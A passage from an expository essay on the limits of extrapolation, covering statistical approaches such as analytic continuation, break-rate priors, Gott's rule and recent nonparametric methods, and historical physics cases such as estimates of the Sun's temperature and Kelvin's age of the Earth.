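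This function is well behaved at √2, where it equals 1/3, but other functions analytic inside the same ellipse become infinite there, and we cannot rule them out from the readings. If the singularities were at 10i and −10i, the ellipse would extend to about 10 on the real line. The useful measure of length here is therefore the gap relative to the distance to the nearest singularity, which is easy to overlook when it lies off the real line.

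Demanet and Townsend achieve this accuracy with an ordinary least-squares polynomial of carefully limited degree. Too low a degree misses part of the function's shape, and too high a degree magnifies the errors in the readings. They also prove that no other procedure can do better in the worst case, except by those slowly varying factors. Once the readings are dense enough, adding more doesn't help against the worst possible pattern of errors, but it does help if the errors are random and independent, because they then partly average out.

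Some methods do much better on particular functions. *Applications of AAA rational approximation* (2025) surveys AAA, an algorithm that fits a ratio of two polynomials. A ratio is infinite wherever its denominator is zero, so it can imitate a singularity that a polynomial cannot. In one of the paper's examples, a polynomial of degree 30 fitted to tanh between −1 and 1 loses all accuracy beyond the nearest singularity, whereas a ratio of degree 7 stays accurate well past it. Demanet and Townsend's proof still holds because it covers every function that is analytic in the ellipse, including some that behave much worse outside it. Trefethen notes that functions in applications usually have only a few isolated singularities.

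The survey also describes a "one-wavelength principle", an unproven rule of thumb. A fit to an oscillating function that is accurate to 13 digits typically continues the function correctly for about one wavelength beyond the data, and a fit accurate to 29 digits does so for about two. If the relation also held at low accuracy, which is itself an extrapolation, a fit accurate to three digits would continue the function correctly for about a quarter of a wavelength. Even that may be optimistic, because according to the survey the algorithm typically fails on noisy data unless the user loosens its tolerance to match the noise.

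### Breaks at an unknown rate

Analytic continuation does not help with a critical point such as freezing, but we can still ask how likely it is that no such point lies between the tested range and a distant case.

The simplest assumption is that breaks come at a constant average rate λ per unit of distance. The chance of crossing a gap of length t without a break is then exp(−λt). If there is an average of one break per 100 units, a rule has a 90 per cent chance of holding for 10 more units, a 37 per cent chance of holding for 100 and a less than 1 per cent chance of holding for 500. Small risks at each step add up in this way, as they did for Norton's 20-year-old man.

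Usually nobody knows λ. Suppose we begin by treating all values of λ as equally likely (a flat *prior*, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing any evidence), and the rule then holds over a tested distance T. That success has probability exp(−λT), so it counts against high values of λ. Averaging over the values in proportion to how well they fit gives the chance of surviving a further distance t:

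∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(T+t)) dλ ÷ ∫₀^∞ e^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t).

A rule therefore has an even chance of surviving a gap as long as the tested range. Its chance is 91 per cent for a gap a tenth as long, 10 per cent for one nine times as long, and 1 per cent for one 99 times as long. For long gaps, these odds are much better than they would be with a known rate of breaks. If we knew that breaks came on average once per length of the tested range, a rule would have only about one chance in 8,000 of surviving a gap nine times that length.

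Ord (2023) uses this calculation in *The Lindy Effect* to explain why things that have lasted a long time often last a long time more. The object need not become sturdier as it ages. A radioactive atom's chance of decaying each year stays the same, but if an atom of unknown type lasts a hundred years, we have good evidence that its type decays slowly. In the same way, a rule's long record of success can justify more confidence without making the next untested stretch any safer.

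Ord shows that the rate need not be constant. If the danger of a break grows in proportion to distance, and we are unsure only how fast it grows, the chance of surviving a gap as long as the tested range falls from a half to a quarter. But the pattern disappears if the danger grows exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age. It also fades over long distances if we are certain that λ is above some minimum, because the chance of survival then depends mainly on that minimum.

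The flat prior is harder to defend. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, use Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of an event on the next trial as (S + 1)/(n + 2) after S events in n trials. Suppose a region has gone ten years without an earthquake. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3 if we count the decade as one trial, but 11/21 if we count each year as a trial. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2, which matches T/(T + t).

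They also try a prior proportional to 1/λ, which has the advantage of not depending on whether we measure time in days or years. If the record contains no earthquakes, this prior implies that there will certainly never be one, which they rightly call absurd. The flat prior may err in the opposite direction, since it allows extremely high rates. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that Laplace's original rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, because it gives an event a 50 per cent chance of happening on the first trial.

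The choice of prior matters less when there have been several breaks to learn from. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance that Chile will go seven and a half years without an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. Two priors give 38 and 24 per cent when the data include only the last three such earthquakes, but 44 and 40 per cent when they include the last fourteen. The choice matters even more for a rule that has never failed, because its record contains no breaks from which to estimate how often they occur.

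### Gott's argument and its critics

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula without mentioning a rate of breaks. He reasoned that if we observe something at no special moment, we are equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime. There is then a 50 per cent chance that we are in the middle half, where its future will be between a third and three times as long as its past. More generally, something that has lasted for a time T will last at least a further t with probability T/(T + t).

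Gott had tried the idea on the Berlin Wall when it was eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), by the physicist Carlton Caves, recounts that Gott gave the Wall a 50 per cent chance of standing for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later. Gott also applied the rule to our species, which he took to be 200,000 years old, and concluded that it had a 95 per cent chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

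Caves (2008), in a sequel also called *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that half of all things in progress at a random moment are in the first half of their lives. But he argues that this has no bearing on a particular thing once we know its age. Half the people in a baseball crowd may be in the first half of their lives, but a 60-year-old spectator doesn't have an even chance of reaching 120. Caves says we should instead start with our prior beliefs about how long such things last, rule out lifetimes shorter than the present age, and keep the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

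To test Gott's confidence in the rule, Caves compiled a list of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. Six were over ten years old. For each of these six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and said his rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

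Gott's successful predictions are no evidence that his rule works for a single play of known age, or for a single scientific rule with a known tested range. Ord says that Gott has had considerable success in predicting how long Broadway plays would run and how long world leaders would stay in power. But Caves points out that a large sample chosen without regard to age is bound to fit Gott's rule, whatever the typical lifetime is.

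Another derivation assigns prior probabilities to total lifetimes L in proportion to 1/L and treats every point in a lifetime as equally likely to be the present. Caves objects that this overlooks that, at a random moment, we are ten times as likely to find something in progress that lasts ten years as something that lasts one. After correcting for this, he finds that the prior must be proportional to 1/L², not 1/L, to give Gott's formula for something of known age. *How to Select Observers* (2020) also arrives at 1/L².

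If we are unsure of λ and give all its values equal weight, the resulting prior for lifetimes is exactly 1/L², the same prior that Gott's argument uses. Gott's argument and the calculation about breaks therefore both assume that we have no idea of the scale on which failures happen. Caves accepts Gott's rule as the best bet for someone in that position, but he thinks the position is rare because we usually know something relevant, such as how long dogs live.

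Knowledge of the material can change these estimates greatly. The spring obeyed Hooke's law up to 500 g, so the formula gives the law about an 83 per cent chance of holding up to 600 g, 10 per cent up to 5 kg and 0.1 per cent up to 500 kg. An engineer who knew the properties of steel wire would put the first figure close to 100 per cent and the others close to zero.

The formula's result also depends on the choice of scale, which the formula does not determine. Suppose a rule has held from 1 to 10 and we want to use it at 100. If breaks are equally likely in each unit of distance, the tested range is 9 units long and the gap is 90, so the chance of survival is 9 per cent. If breaks are equally likely in each power of ten, the tested range and the gap are the same length, so the chance is 50 per cent.

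### What recent statistics can extrapolate

Statisticians have recently tried to specify which assumptions allow extrapolation when nobody knows the right formula. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, start from the fact that even infinitely many readings determine a function only where the readings were taken. They sort the usual extra assumptions into three groups: a formula that holds everywhere, a general property such as smoothness or repetition, and a mechanism such as a physical law.

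Their own proposal assumes a general property, that the function is no more extreme outside the data than inside. In the simplest version, the slope outside stays between the lowest and highest slopes found inside. This assumption gives upper and lower bounds that meet within the data and usually move apart as the distance from the data grows.

We can test this on the curve y = x + 0.01x², which we assume we know perfectly between 1 and 10. Its slope there runs from 1.02 to 1.20 and its value at 10 is 11, so if the slope stays within that range, the value at x = 100 is between 102.8 and 119. The true value is 200, because the slope has risen to 3 by then. Pfister and Bühlmann also allow the same assumption to be applied to the rate at which the slope changes. That rate is constant for this curve, so both bounds equal 200 exactly. The two pairs of bounds use the same data and differ only in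 which feature of the curve we assume will continue.

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, find that noise can help with extrapolation. Suppose doctors prescribe up to 2 mg of a drug, but the amount each patient absorbs varies around the prescribed dose. A patient prescribed 2 mg may absorb as much as a typical patient would from 3 mg, so the data include responses to doses above 2 mg. In symbols, the response is Y = g(X + η), where X is the prescribed dose, η is the variation in absorption, and g relates the absorbed dose to the response.

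Shen and Meinshausen prove that if g always rises or always falls, its shape can be learned some way beyond the largest prescribed dose. This requires modeling the whole spread of responses at each dose, because the average doesn't contain enough information. The method works better when absorption varies more. In one sense, this is less of an extrapolation than it seems, because the drug has already acted at the higher doses.

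The method depends on where the noise enters. If everyone absorbs exactly the prescribed dose and the noise comes from measuring the response, so that Y = g(X) + η, no reading depends on what g does above 2 mg. Shen and Meinshausen show that in this case g cannot be extended without much stronger assumptions, such as that g is a straight line. In the quadratic models they analyse, their method then defaults to a straight line, which is less erratic than alternatives such as flexible neural networks, which can fit the data almost perfectly and behave arbitrarily just outside their range.

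In *Progression*, Buriticá and Engelke (2024) use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the risk of rare floods. They convert both variables to a common scale based on how rare each value is. They assume that, on this scale, the typical response comes to follow a simple, nearly straight relationship with X as X gets very large, whatever happens in the middle of the data. They fit this relationship to the most extreme observations, extend it and convert the result back to the original units.

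Buriticá and Engelke show that the assumption holds for a wide range of models, including those in which the noise comes from measuring the response. This is compatible with Shen and Meinshausen's result because the two papers treat the range of the data differently. Shen and Meinshausen suppose that X never exceeds a fixed limit in the data, however many readings there are, whereas Buriticá and Engelke let the largest observed value keep growing as readings accumulate, so that the data eventually reach the region in which the relationship becomes simple.

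The guarantee is that the percentage error shrinks towards zero as the edge of the data moves outwards, even for predictions some way beyond that edge. How far beyond depends on how quickly the extreme values settle into their long-run pattern. For a few distributions, such as the exponential, they follow the pattern exactly, so the extreme-value formula holds at any distance beyond the data. But the guarantee doesn't establish whether a particular sample extends far enough for the pattern to hold. An engineer with fifty years of river levels has the same problem, since the largest floods on record may still be too small to show how the rarest ones behave.

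### Whether the assumptions hold in the gap

Each of these results needs an assumption about the untested region that data from the tested range cannot prove. Even assuming unlimited smoothness isn't enough to determine what happens there. Consider a function that equals zero up to x = 10 and 100 × exp(−1/(x − 10)) after that. It has no jumps or corners, and its slope, the slope's rate of change, and every further rate of change are zero at x = 10. Measurements up to that point would show no sign of the later rise, yet the function reaches 37 by x = 11 and 90 by x = 20. The theorems on analytic functions exclude such functions by definition, so applying them to a real quantity means assuming that it doesn't behave this way.

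Support for the assumptions has to come from elsewhere, and an obvious fact about the quantity may not be enough. For instance, a proportion must stay between 0 and 1, but Trefethen's theorem requires a bound that also holds at complex numbers. The function 1/(1 + x²) stays between 0 and 1 at every real number but is infinite at i. A known mechanism is more useful because it may justify a formula, and some critical points are preceded by warning signs. Without such knowledge, the experimenter can still prove how large the error at x = 100 would be if the rule stayed linear, but must take a reading beyond x = 10 to find out whether it does.

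## Cases from physics: failures and successes

Physicists have often gone on to measure what an earlier extrapolation could only estimate. Estimates of the Sun's temperature are an especially useful case because nineteenth-century scientists applied different rules to similar measurements of sunlight and got answers from about 1,400 °C to 10 million °C.

### The temperature of the Sun

In 1837 the physicist Claude Pouillet measured how fast sunlight warmed water. Allowing for what the air absorbs, he concluded that each square centimetre facing the Sun receives 1.7633 calories a minute, where one calorie warms a gram of water by 1 °C. The modern value is about 1.95. Sunlight spreads out as it travels, so the heat leaving each square centimetre of the Sun must be far greater. Pouillet's figure for that heat was 84,888 calories a minute, according to James in *Thermodynamics and Sources of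 Solar Heat, 1846-1862*.

To convert that into a temperature, we need a rule for how radiated heat depends on temperature, and one known point to start from. According to Crepeau's *Josef Stefan*, the Austrian physicist estimated that a surface at 100 °C loses 697.8 watts per square metre to surroundings at 0 °C, or almost exactly 1 calorie per square centimetre per minute. Scientists of the time used various starting points, but using this one throughout lets us compare three rules fairly.

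Newton assumed that radiated heat rises in proportion to temperature. If 100 degrees produce 1 calorie, then 84,888 calories require about 8.5 million degrees.

Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit proposed in 1817 that the heat a body radiates is multiplied by 1.0077 for every additional degree, so it doubles about every 90 degrees. By this law, a surface at 100 °C that loses a net 1 calorie to surroundings at 0 °C emits 1.87 calories, and the same surface at 0 °C would emit 0.87. The Sun's output is about 98,000 times the 0 °C figure, which is 16.6 doublings. At 90 degrees per doubling, the law gives the Sun a temperature of about 1,500 °C.

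Stefan proposed in 1879 that radiated heat grows as the fourth power of absolute temperature, measured in kelvins (K) from −273 °C. By this law, a surface at 373 K emits 1.40 calories and one at 273 K emits 0.40. The Sun's output is about 60,500 times 1.40, so its temperature is 373 K times the fourth root of 60,500, which is 15.7. That gives about 5,850 K, or 5,580 °C. The modern figure is about 5,770 K, or 5,500 °C.

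The table gives the net heat lost to surroundings at 0 °C under each rule, in calories per square centimetre per minute.

| Rule | At 200 °C | At 300 °C | At 1,200 °C | Sun's temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | 2.0 | 3.0 | 12 | 8,500,000 °C |
| Dulong and Petit | 3.2 | 7.8 | 8,600 | 1,500 °C |
| Stefan | 3.2 | 7.4 | 341 | 5,580 °C |

Dulong and Petit heated their bulb only to about 300 °C. Up to that temperature, their rule and Stefan's differ by about 5 per cent, too little for their experiment to detect reliably. At 1,200 °C the two rules differ by a factor of 25. Stefan worked out that Dulong and Petit had failed to remove from their results the heat carried away by the gas around the bulb. He estimated that this heat made up 10 to 15 per cent of the cooling for a bare glass bulb and up to half for a silvered one.

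Newton's rule was already badly wrong at 300 °C, and the French experimenter De la Roche had pointed out in 1812 that it held only at low temperatures. Several scientists still used it half a century later to estimate the Sun's temperature. Agnes Clerke, a historian of astronomy, collected their results in *Temperature of the Sun*, a chapter from the early 1900s. John James Waterston got 7,156,000 °C, and Jacques-Louis Soret got 10 million °C from readings on Mont Blanc. Vicaire applied Dulong and Petit's rule to Soret's data and got 1,398 °C.

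Some of these answers could be ruled out without a better law. A lens cannot heat an object above the temperature of the light's source, but burning glasses vaporised platinum, which melts at about the highest temperature Pouillet had calculated for the Sun. Vicaire's figure was below the melting point of iron, although astronomers had found iron vapour in the Sun's atmosphere. The Italian physicist Rosetti tried both rules on an oxyhydrogen flame, whose temperature Robert Bunsen had put at 2,800 °C. Newton's rule gave 45,000 °C and Dulong and Petit's gave 870 °C.

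### Shortening the gap

Stefan based his best-known estimate of the Sun's temperature on a source much hotter than boiling water. Soret had found that the Sun delivered 29 times as much heat as a disc heated by an oxyhydrogen flame to between 1,900 and 2,000 °C and placed so that it looked as large as the Sun. Stefan assumed that the atmosphere had absorbed a third of the sunlight, which raised the ratio to 43.5. The fourth root of 43.5 is 2.57, and multiplying the disc's temperature of about 2,220 K by 2.57 gives about 5,700 K, or 5,430 °C.

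The hotter starting point would also have improved the other rules' estimates. Starting from the disc, Newton's rule gives about 85,000 °C and Dulong and Petit's gives 2,440 °C. Both are still wrong, but the higher estimate is now 35 times the lower, down from more than 5,000 times when we started from boiling water. The length of the extrapolation therefore mattered a great deal to someone who did not know which rule was right.

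Errors in measuring sunlight mattered less to someone who had the right rule, because under the fourth-power law even a large error has a small effect on the calculated temperature of the Sun. If Stefan had ignored absorption by the atmosphere, he would have got about 5,160 K. The American astronomer Samuel Langley later overestimated the strength of sunlight by about 57 per cent, which would raise the calculated temperature by only 12 per cent.

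But a rule tested closer to the Sun's temperature than Stefan's could still do worse. In 1878 Rosetti published a formula that Clerke says he had tested successfully up to 2,000 °C, well above the 1,200 °C Stefan relied on for his high-temperature check. Rosetti's formula gave about 20,000 °C for the Sun. Clerke complained that it was "guaranteed by no principle, and hence not to be trusted out of sight".

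Stefan's law had no principle behind it either when he proposed it, and some of the evidence that encouraged him was wrong. He relied on John Tyndall's measurements of a glowing platinum wire, whose radiation appeared to increase by a factor of 11.7 between 525 and 1,200 °C. The fourth-power law predicts a factor of 11.6, Newton's rule 2.3, and Dulong and Petit's 177. According to Crepeau, later work put the true ratio for platinum at 18.6. Platinum is not a perfect radiator, so it doesn't follow the law exactly, and the error in the measurements happened to offset the difference.

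An accurate ratio would still have ruled out the two older rules, but 18.6 corresponds to a power of about 4.8 rather than 4. If Stefan had adopted that power and started from the heat loss at 100 °C, he would have calculated about 3,500 °C for the Sun. He was therefore partly lucky. He acknowledged that his analysis was uncertain, saying that his estimate of the heat loss had a "hypothetical nature".

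The law did not depend on this luck for long. In 1884 Ludwig Boltzmann, Stefan's former student, derived it by treating radiation in a closed box as though it were a gas. Radiation with energy u per unit of volume presses on the walls with a pressure p = u/3. The laws of thermodynamics require that

u = T(dp/dT) − p,

where T is the absolute temperature. Substituting u/3 for p gives 4u = T(du/dT), and this is true only if u is proportional to T⁴.

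This argument does not depend on 300 °C or any other particular temperature, so it applies to the Sun as well as to a heated bulb, provided that thermodynamics and the theory of light hold in both places. *The eponymous, anonymous Joseph Stefan* (Crepeau, 2012) describes how physicists thought little of Stefan's law until Boltzmann derived it. They were right to be more confident afterwards, although nobody had taken a new reading at 5,500 °C, because the evidence for thermodynamics now also supported applying the law to the Sun. This is close to what Norton means by facts that license an inference.

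All these temperatures are for the Sun's visible surface. The centre is at about 15 million degrees, but this does not make Waterston or Soret right, because they were estimating the temperature of whatever emitted the light from the surface. Estimates for the interior were based on the jets of gas that rise from the Sun. The German astronomer Zöllner used them in 1870 to calculate that the layer just under the surface must be at 68,400 °C or more. In 1884 Hirn used faster jets to argue for an interior of at least 2 million degrees. Clerke objected that nobody knew how the jets formed.

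### Langley's prism: a short gap that failed

Langley also showed that an extrapolation had failed over a much shorter distance. In 1880 he invented the bolometer, which detects heat by its effect on the electrical resistance of a thin metal strip. He used it to study infrared rays, which lie beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. The longest waves found in sunlight until then measured about 1.2 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), and according to Clerke this was also thought to be the theoretical maximum. In 1881 Langley detected waves of nearly 3 microns from the top of Mount Whitney in California, which showed that the theoretical limit was wrong.

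To go further into the infrared, Langley had to replace his glass prisms with rock salt, because glass blocks long infrared waves and rock salt lets them through. A prism bends each wavelength by a different amount, so he could work out a wavelength from the bending if he knew how the two were related for rock salt. He measured this relationship, called the dispersion curve, out to 5.3 microns. He could detect heat well beyond that point, but he had to estimate its wavelength by extending the curve, which by then looked nearly straight.

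In the 1890s Heinrich Rubens and others measured longer waves and found that the curve bends. In modern data for rock salt, the refractive index, which measures how strongly the salt bends light, falls from 1.5265 at 2 microns to 1.5179 at 5.3. A straight line between those two points is off by at most about 0.0004. But someone who extended that line to longer waves would mistake an 8-micron wave for one of 9.6 microns, a 10-micron wave for one of 14, and a 12-micron wave for one of nearly 20.

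Extrapolating from 5.3 to 10 microns, less than one doubling, produces an error of about 40 per cent. The cause is an unrecognised term, like the curvature of the Earth in the football field example. Rock salt strongly absorbs waves of about 60 microns, and this absorption also lowers the refractive index at shorter wavelengths. The effect grows roughly as the square of the wavelength, so it is tiny for visible light and has only slightly begun to steepen the curve at 5 microns.

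A different formula could have covered the same gap. Suppose Langley had written the square of the refractive index as

n² = a + b/λ² − cλ²,

where λ is the wavelength, the second term describes absorption in the ultraviolet and the third describes absorption in the infrared. If we fit this to exact values at 2, 3.5 and 5.3 microns, it identifies the 10-micron wave as 10.1 microns. Small errors in the readings would make the result less accurate, but it would still be much better than the straight line. The data and the length of the extrapolation are the same in both cases. What the second formula adds is a reason to expect the curve to bend.

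A formula can occasionally succeed without such a reason. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found that the wavelengths of hydrogen's four visible lines follow the pattern

λ = 364.56 × n²/(n² − 4) nanometres,

with n equal to 3, 4, 5 and 6. Nobody knew why. Astronomers later found 27 lines of the series in the glowing gas around the Sun, close to where the formula put them. Counted by n, this extends the rule from 6 to 29, but the wavelengths themselves only fall from 410 to 366 nanometres, and in the formula they can never fall below 364.56. An explanation had to wait for Niels Bohr's theory of the atom in 1913.

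### Kelvin and the age of the Sun

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used correct laws but got ages that were far too short. Energy conservation implies that a shining Sun must be using up some source of energy. The German physician Julius Robert Mayer calculated in 1848 that burning fuel could not have kept it shining for even 5,000 years. Thomson at first thought that falling meteors supplied the heat, and he concluded in 1854 that the Sun could hardly have shone for much more than 32,000 years (Kragh 2016, *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910*).

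He later accepted a theory proposed by Hermann von Helmholtz, in which the Sun shrinks under its own gravity and converts the energy into heat. If its density is uniform, contraction from a very large cloud releases

E = (3/5)GM²/R,

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass and R is its radius. With modern values this comes to 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so the supply would last 19 million years. In fact only half of this energy can escape as light, because the rest goes into heating the Sun's interior.

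In 1862 Thomson thought the Sun had most probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years, and almost certainly for less than 500 million. By 1887 he had lowered his estimate to 20 million. The actual age is about 4.6 billion years. The Sun is powered by fusing hydrogen into helium, which converts 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass into energy. Fusing a tenth of the Sun's mass can power it for about 10 billion years.

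Energy conservation and the formula for contraction were sound, but Thomson wrongly treated the energy sources known to physicists as a complete list. This sort of mistake worried Stanford, since nobody in 1862 could have described a nuclear reaction. Thomson allowed for unknown sources only when discussing the future, writing that life on Earth could not last many million years more "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation". He could have applied the same condition to the past, because an unknown source would have lengthened both.

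People at the time also had reasons for doubt. Most geologists and evolutionary biologists thought they needed at least 100 million years. Darwin had calculated 300 million years for the erosion of the Weald, a valley in southern England, but he had only assumed a rate at which the sea wears away cliffs, and he dropped the calculation from later editions of the *Origin of Species*. The contraction theory was difficult to check directly. On Thomson's figures, the Sun's radius would shrink by about 35 metres a year, which would change its apparent radius by about 0.005 seconds of arc in a century, far too little for anyone to see.

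Radioactivity offered a possible source of extra energy, but it did not settle the question immediately. Kragh quotes the American astronomer Charles Abbot, who in 1911 still preferred "known causes" to "radio-activity of undiscovered materials". That preference is usually sensible. Physicists rightly reject most proposals for unknown sources of energy, and if they always had to allow for one, they could not have estimated the Sun's age at all.

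### Perry's objection and the age of the Earth

Thomson's separate calculation for the Earth was also far too low, for a reason that someone could have found without nuclear physics. He assumed that the Earth began as a uniformly hot solid and has been losing heat by conduction ever since. As it cools, the cold outer layer thickens and the temperature rises less steeply with depth. The age is therefore

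t = T₀²/(πκG²),

where T₀ is the initial temperature, κ measures how quickly heat diffuses through rock, and G now stands for the rise in temperature per unit of depth near the surface.

Thomson took T₀ as 7,000 °F, κ as 400 square feet a year and G as 1 °F for every 50 feet, which gives an age of about 97 million years. He allowed a range from 20 to 400 million years because the values were uncertain, and in 1897 he favoured 20 to 40 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than ten times his original upper limit. His range allowed for uncertainty in the values, but not in the formula itself. The interval around the straight line in the previous section was too narrow for the same reason.

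The temperature measurements came from mines and wells that reached only a small fraction of the way to the Earth's centre. In 1895 John Perry, an engineer who had once been Thomson's assistant, questioned whether heat moves through the deep interior as it does through rock near the surface. If the interior carries heat more readily, perhaps because part of the interior flows, heat from great depths can keep replacing what the surface loses. The steep rise in temperature near the surface could then last much longer, and Perry found that ages of two or three billion years were possible for the Earth.

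In Thomson's model, nearly all the heat lost in 97 million years comes from about the outer 200 kilometres, and the rest of the Earth stays as hot as it was at the start. If the whole interior can contribute, far more heat is available. At the rate of loss implied by Thomson's figures, cooling the whole Earth by 1,000 degrees would take roughly 3 billion years.

Adding radioactive heat to Thomson's model would not have been enough to correct his estimate of the Earth's age, although popular accounts often blame his error on radioactivity, which physicists discovered in 1896. Suppose radioactive elements in the crust produce half of the rise in temperature with depth that miners measured. Cooling then accounts for only the other half, and because the estimated age depends on the inverse square of that part, it rises fourfold, to about 390 million years. Radioactive heat from far below cannot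 reach the surface in time by conduction alone. Perry's objection was more important. He made it before anyone knew about radioactivity, but most scientists paid little attention to it.

Thomson had no way to identify the energy source missing from his treatment of the Sun. But the process he left out of his treatment of the Earth was familiar to everyone from boiling water. An expert could have been expected to consider whether it also occurred inside the Earth, and one expert did consider it.

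### Rules that come with an estimate of their own error

Effective theories have a stated scale beyond which they may fail, and they also come with an estimate of the error as that scale approaches. Newton's formula for the energy of motion, ½mv², is a simple example. In Einstein's special relativity the energy is

½mv²(1 + ¾(v/c)² + ⅝(v/c)⁴ + …),

where m is the mass, v is the speed and c is the speed of light. The second term in the brackets is the first correction to Newton's value. The table compares it with the actual excess over that value.

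| Speed | First correction | Actual excess |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s (an airliner, roughly) | 0.000000000075% | the same |
| 30 km/s (the Earth in its orbit) | 0.00000075% | the same |
| One-tenth of the speed of light | 0.75% | 0.76% |
| Half the speed of light | 19% | 24% |
| Nine-tenths of the speed of light | 61% | 220% |

At the speed of an airliner, the error in Newton's formula is less than one part in a trillion. The estimate of that error becomes less accurate as the speed approaches that of light, but it also grows, so physicists can tell when the formula is about to fail, which they could not do with Langley's straight line.

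We know the correction from Einstein's theory, but some of the same reasoning is possible without it. Suppose physicists had never heard of relativity but had checked ½mv² to one part in a million at some speed. If the first missing term, relative to Newton's value, grows as the square of the speed, it can be at most 0.01 per cent at ten times that speed and 1 per cent at a hundred times. At a thousand times, it could be as large as Newton's value. More precise tests would therefore support a longer extrapolation.

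But this depends on knowing how the missing term grows. If it grows as the fourth power, a formula checked to one part in a million could be wrong by 1 per cent at only ten times the tested speed. Symmetry can narrow the options, though it does not exclude an abrupt change. For example, the energy of a moving ball cannot depend on whether it is going left or right, so it cannot contain a term in v or v³.

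The physicist Sean Carroll uses this kind of reasoning to argue that the laws behind everyday events, such as chemistry, weather and the working of the brain, are already completely known at the level of particles and forces. His claim covers matter at moderate energies in weak gravity, but not black holes, the early universe or dark matter. He does not mean that we understand the everyday events themselves, or that physics is nearly finished.

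His argument starts from quantum field theory, the framework in which physicists describe particles and all the forces except strong gravity. In this theory, smashing electrons or atomic nuclei together can create any particle that can noticeably push on them. Colliders have reached energies of more than 10¹² electronvolts, whereas a typical chemical reaction involves a few electronvolts per atom. A new particle that colliders have missed must therefore be too heavy or too short-lived, or interact too weakly with ordinary matter, to affect a living cell. Experiments with hanging weights also rule out new forces as strong as gravity that act over distances greater than about a tenth of a millimetre.

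If the effects of undiscovered heavy particles shrink as the square of the energy, they are smaller by a factor of 10²⁴ at 1 electronvolt than at 10¹². Carroll's conclusion is hardly an extrapolation in energy, since everyday energies are well inside the tested range. But it is a long extrapolation in complexity, because physicists test these laws on collisions between a few particles, and a brain contains around 10²⁶ atoms.

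Critics can reply that the argument assumes the framework it is supposed to defend. The link between pushing on a particle and creating one is a theorem of quantum field theory, so it would not constrain a law that appears only when matter is organised in a certain way. Cartwright, who doubted that mechanics covers a banknote blown across a square, would not accept an inference from collider experiments to brains. Carroll concedes that the framework could be wrong, but asks how it could fail in a brain without spoiling its very accurate predictions elsewhere.

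Nobody has measured an electron in living tissue breaking the known laws. This makes it very probable that electrons there obey those laws, but the conclusion still depends on the theoretical framework. Such estimates go wrong in one well-known case. The same reasoning suggests that empty space should contain an energy density set by the highest energies at which the theory holds. If those are about 10¹² electronvolts, the expected density is more than 50 powers of ten larger than the value astronomers infer from the expansion of the universe, and physicists do not agree on why.

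### Gravity across the universe

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is the basis of modern cosmology. In 2003 the cosmologists James Peebles and Bharat Ratra pointed out that the theory's best precision tests involved the Solar System and pairs of orbiting stars, at distances up to about 10¹³ centimetres. Cosmology applies the theory to the observable universe, whose scale is about 10²⁸ centimetres, fifteen powers of ten larger.

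Peebles and Ratra compared the extrapolation of general relativity to cosmic scales with an equally long step in particle physics. The Planck energy, where physicists expect both quantum theory and general relativity to need replacing, is fifteen powers of ten above the 10¹² electronvolts of the largest accelerators. They gave two reasons why the step to large distances had alarmed nobody. The known problems with general relativity concern very small distances, and no one had a credible reason to expect trouble at large ones. Also, if the theory were badly wrong at cosmic scales, it should already have clashed with observations. They found these reasons comforting but not conclusive.

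They also described a way to test the extrapolation. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, slightly denser regions of the early universe grow at the same relative rate, whatever their size. If gravity were stronger than that at great distances, large regions would grow faster than small ones. To check, astronomers can compare the pattern in the cosmic microwave background, light from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, with the distribution of galaxies today.

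Later observations have supported general relativity. In 2017 detectors picked up gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars about 130 million light-years away, and a flash of gamma rays arrived 1.7 seconds later. The waves and the light must have travelled at the same speed to within a few parts in 10¹⁵, as the theory predicts. This result ruled out many rival theories. In 2024 researchers used the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a survey telescope in Arizona, to trace the growth of cosmic structure with nearly 6 million galaxies and quasars. The growth they measured agreed with general relativity.

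This agreement requires ingredients that nobody has detected directly. Ordinary matter makes up about 5 per cent of the universe in the standard model of cosmology. The rest is dark matter, which astronomers detect only through its gravity, and dark energy, which speeds up the expansion. Peebles and Ratra called these ingredients hypothetical and pointed out that cosmologists had introduced them to make the theory fit.

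Astronomers had faced the same choice before, between proposing unseen matter and revising the law of gravity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune in 1846. In 1859 he discovered that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's law predicted, and he again proposed unseen matter. For a while Thomson hoped that this matter was the supply of meteors he needed to explain the Sun's heat. But the matter didn't exist. Newton's law was slightly wrong, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun, but applying the law there was not a long extrapolation from Venus, and only very precise observations exposed the error.

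The main alternative to dark matter is modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, which Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983. In MOND, gravity departs from Newton's law when the acceleration it causes falls below about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. The extrapolation from planets to galaxies should then be measured in acceleration rather than distance. Neptune's acceleration towards the Sun is about 55,000 times this threshold, while the Sun's acceleration towards the centre of the Milky Way is less than twice it. If Milgrom is right, tests on planets never came near the conditions in which the law changes, and stars in the outer parts of galaxies are below the threshold.

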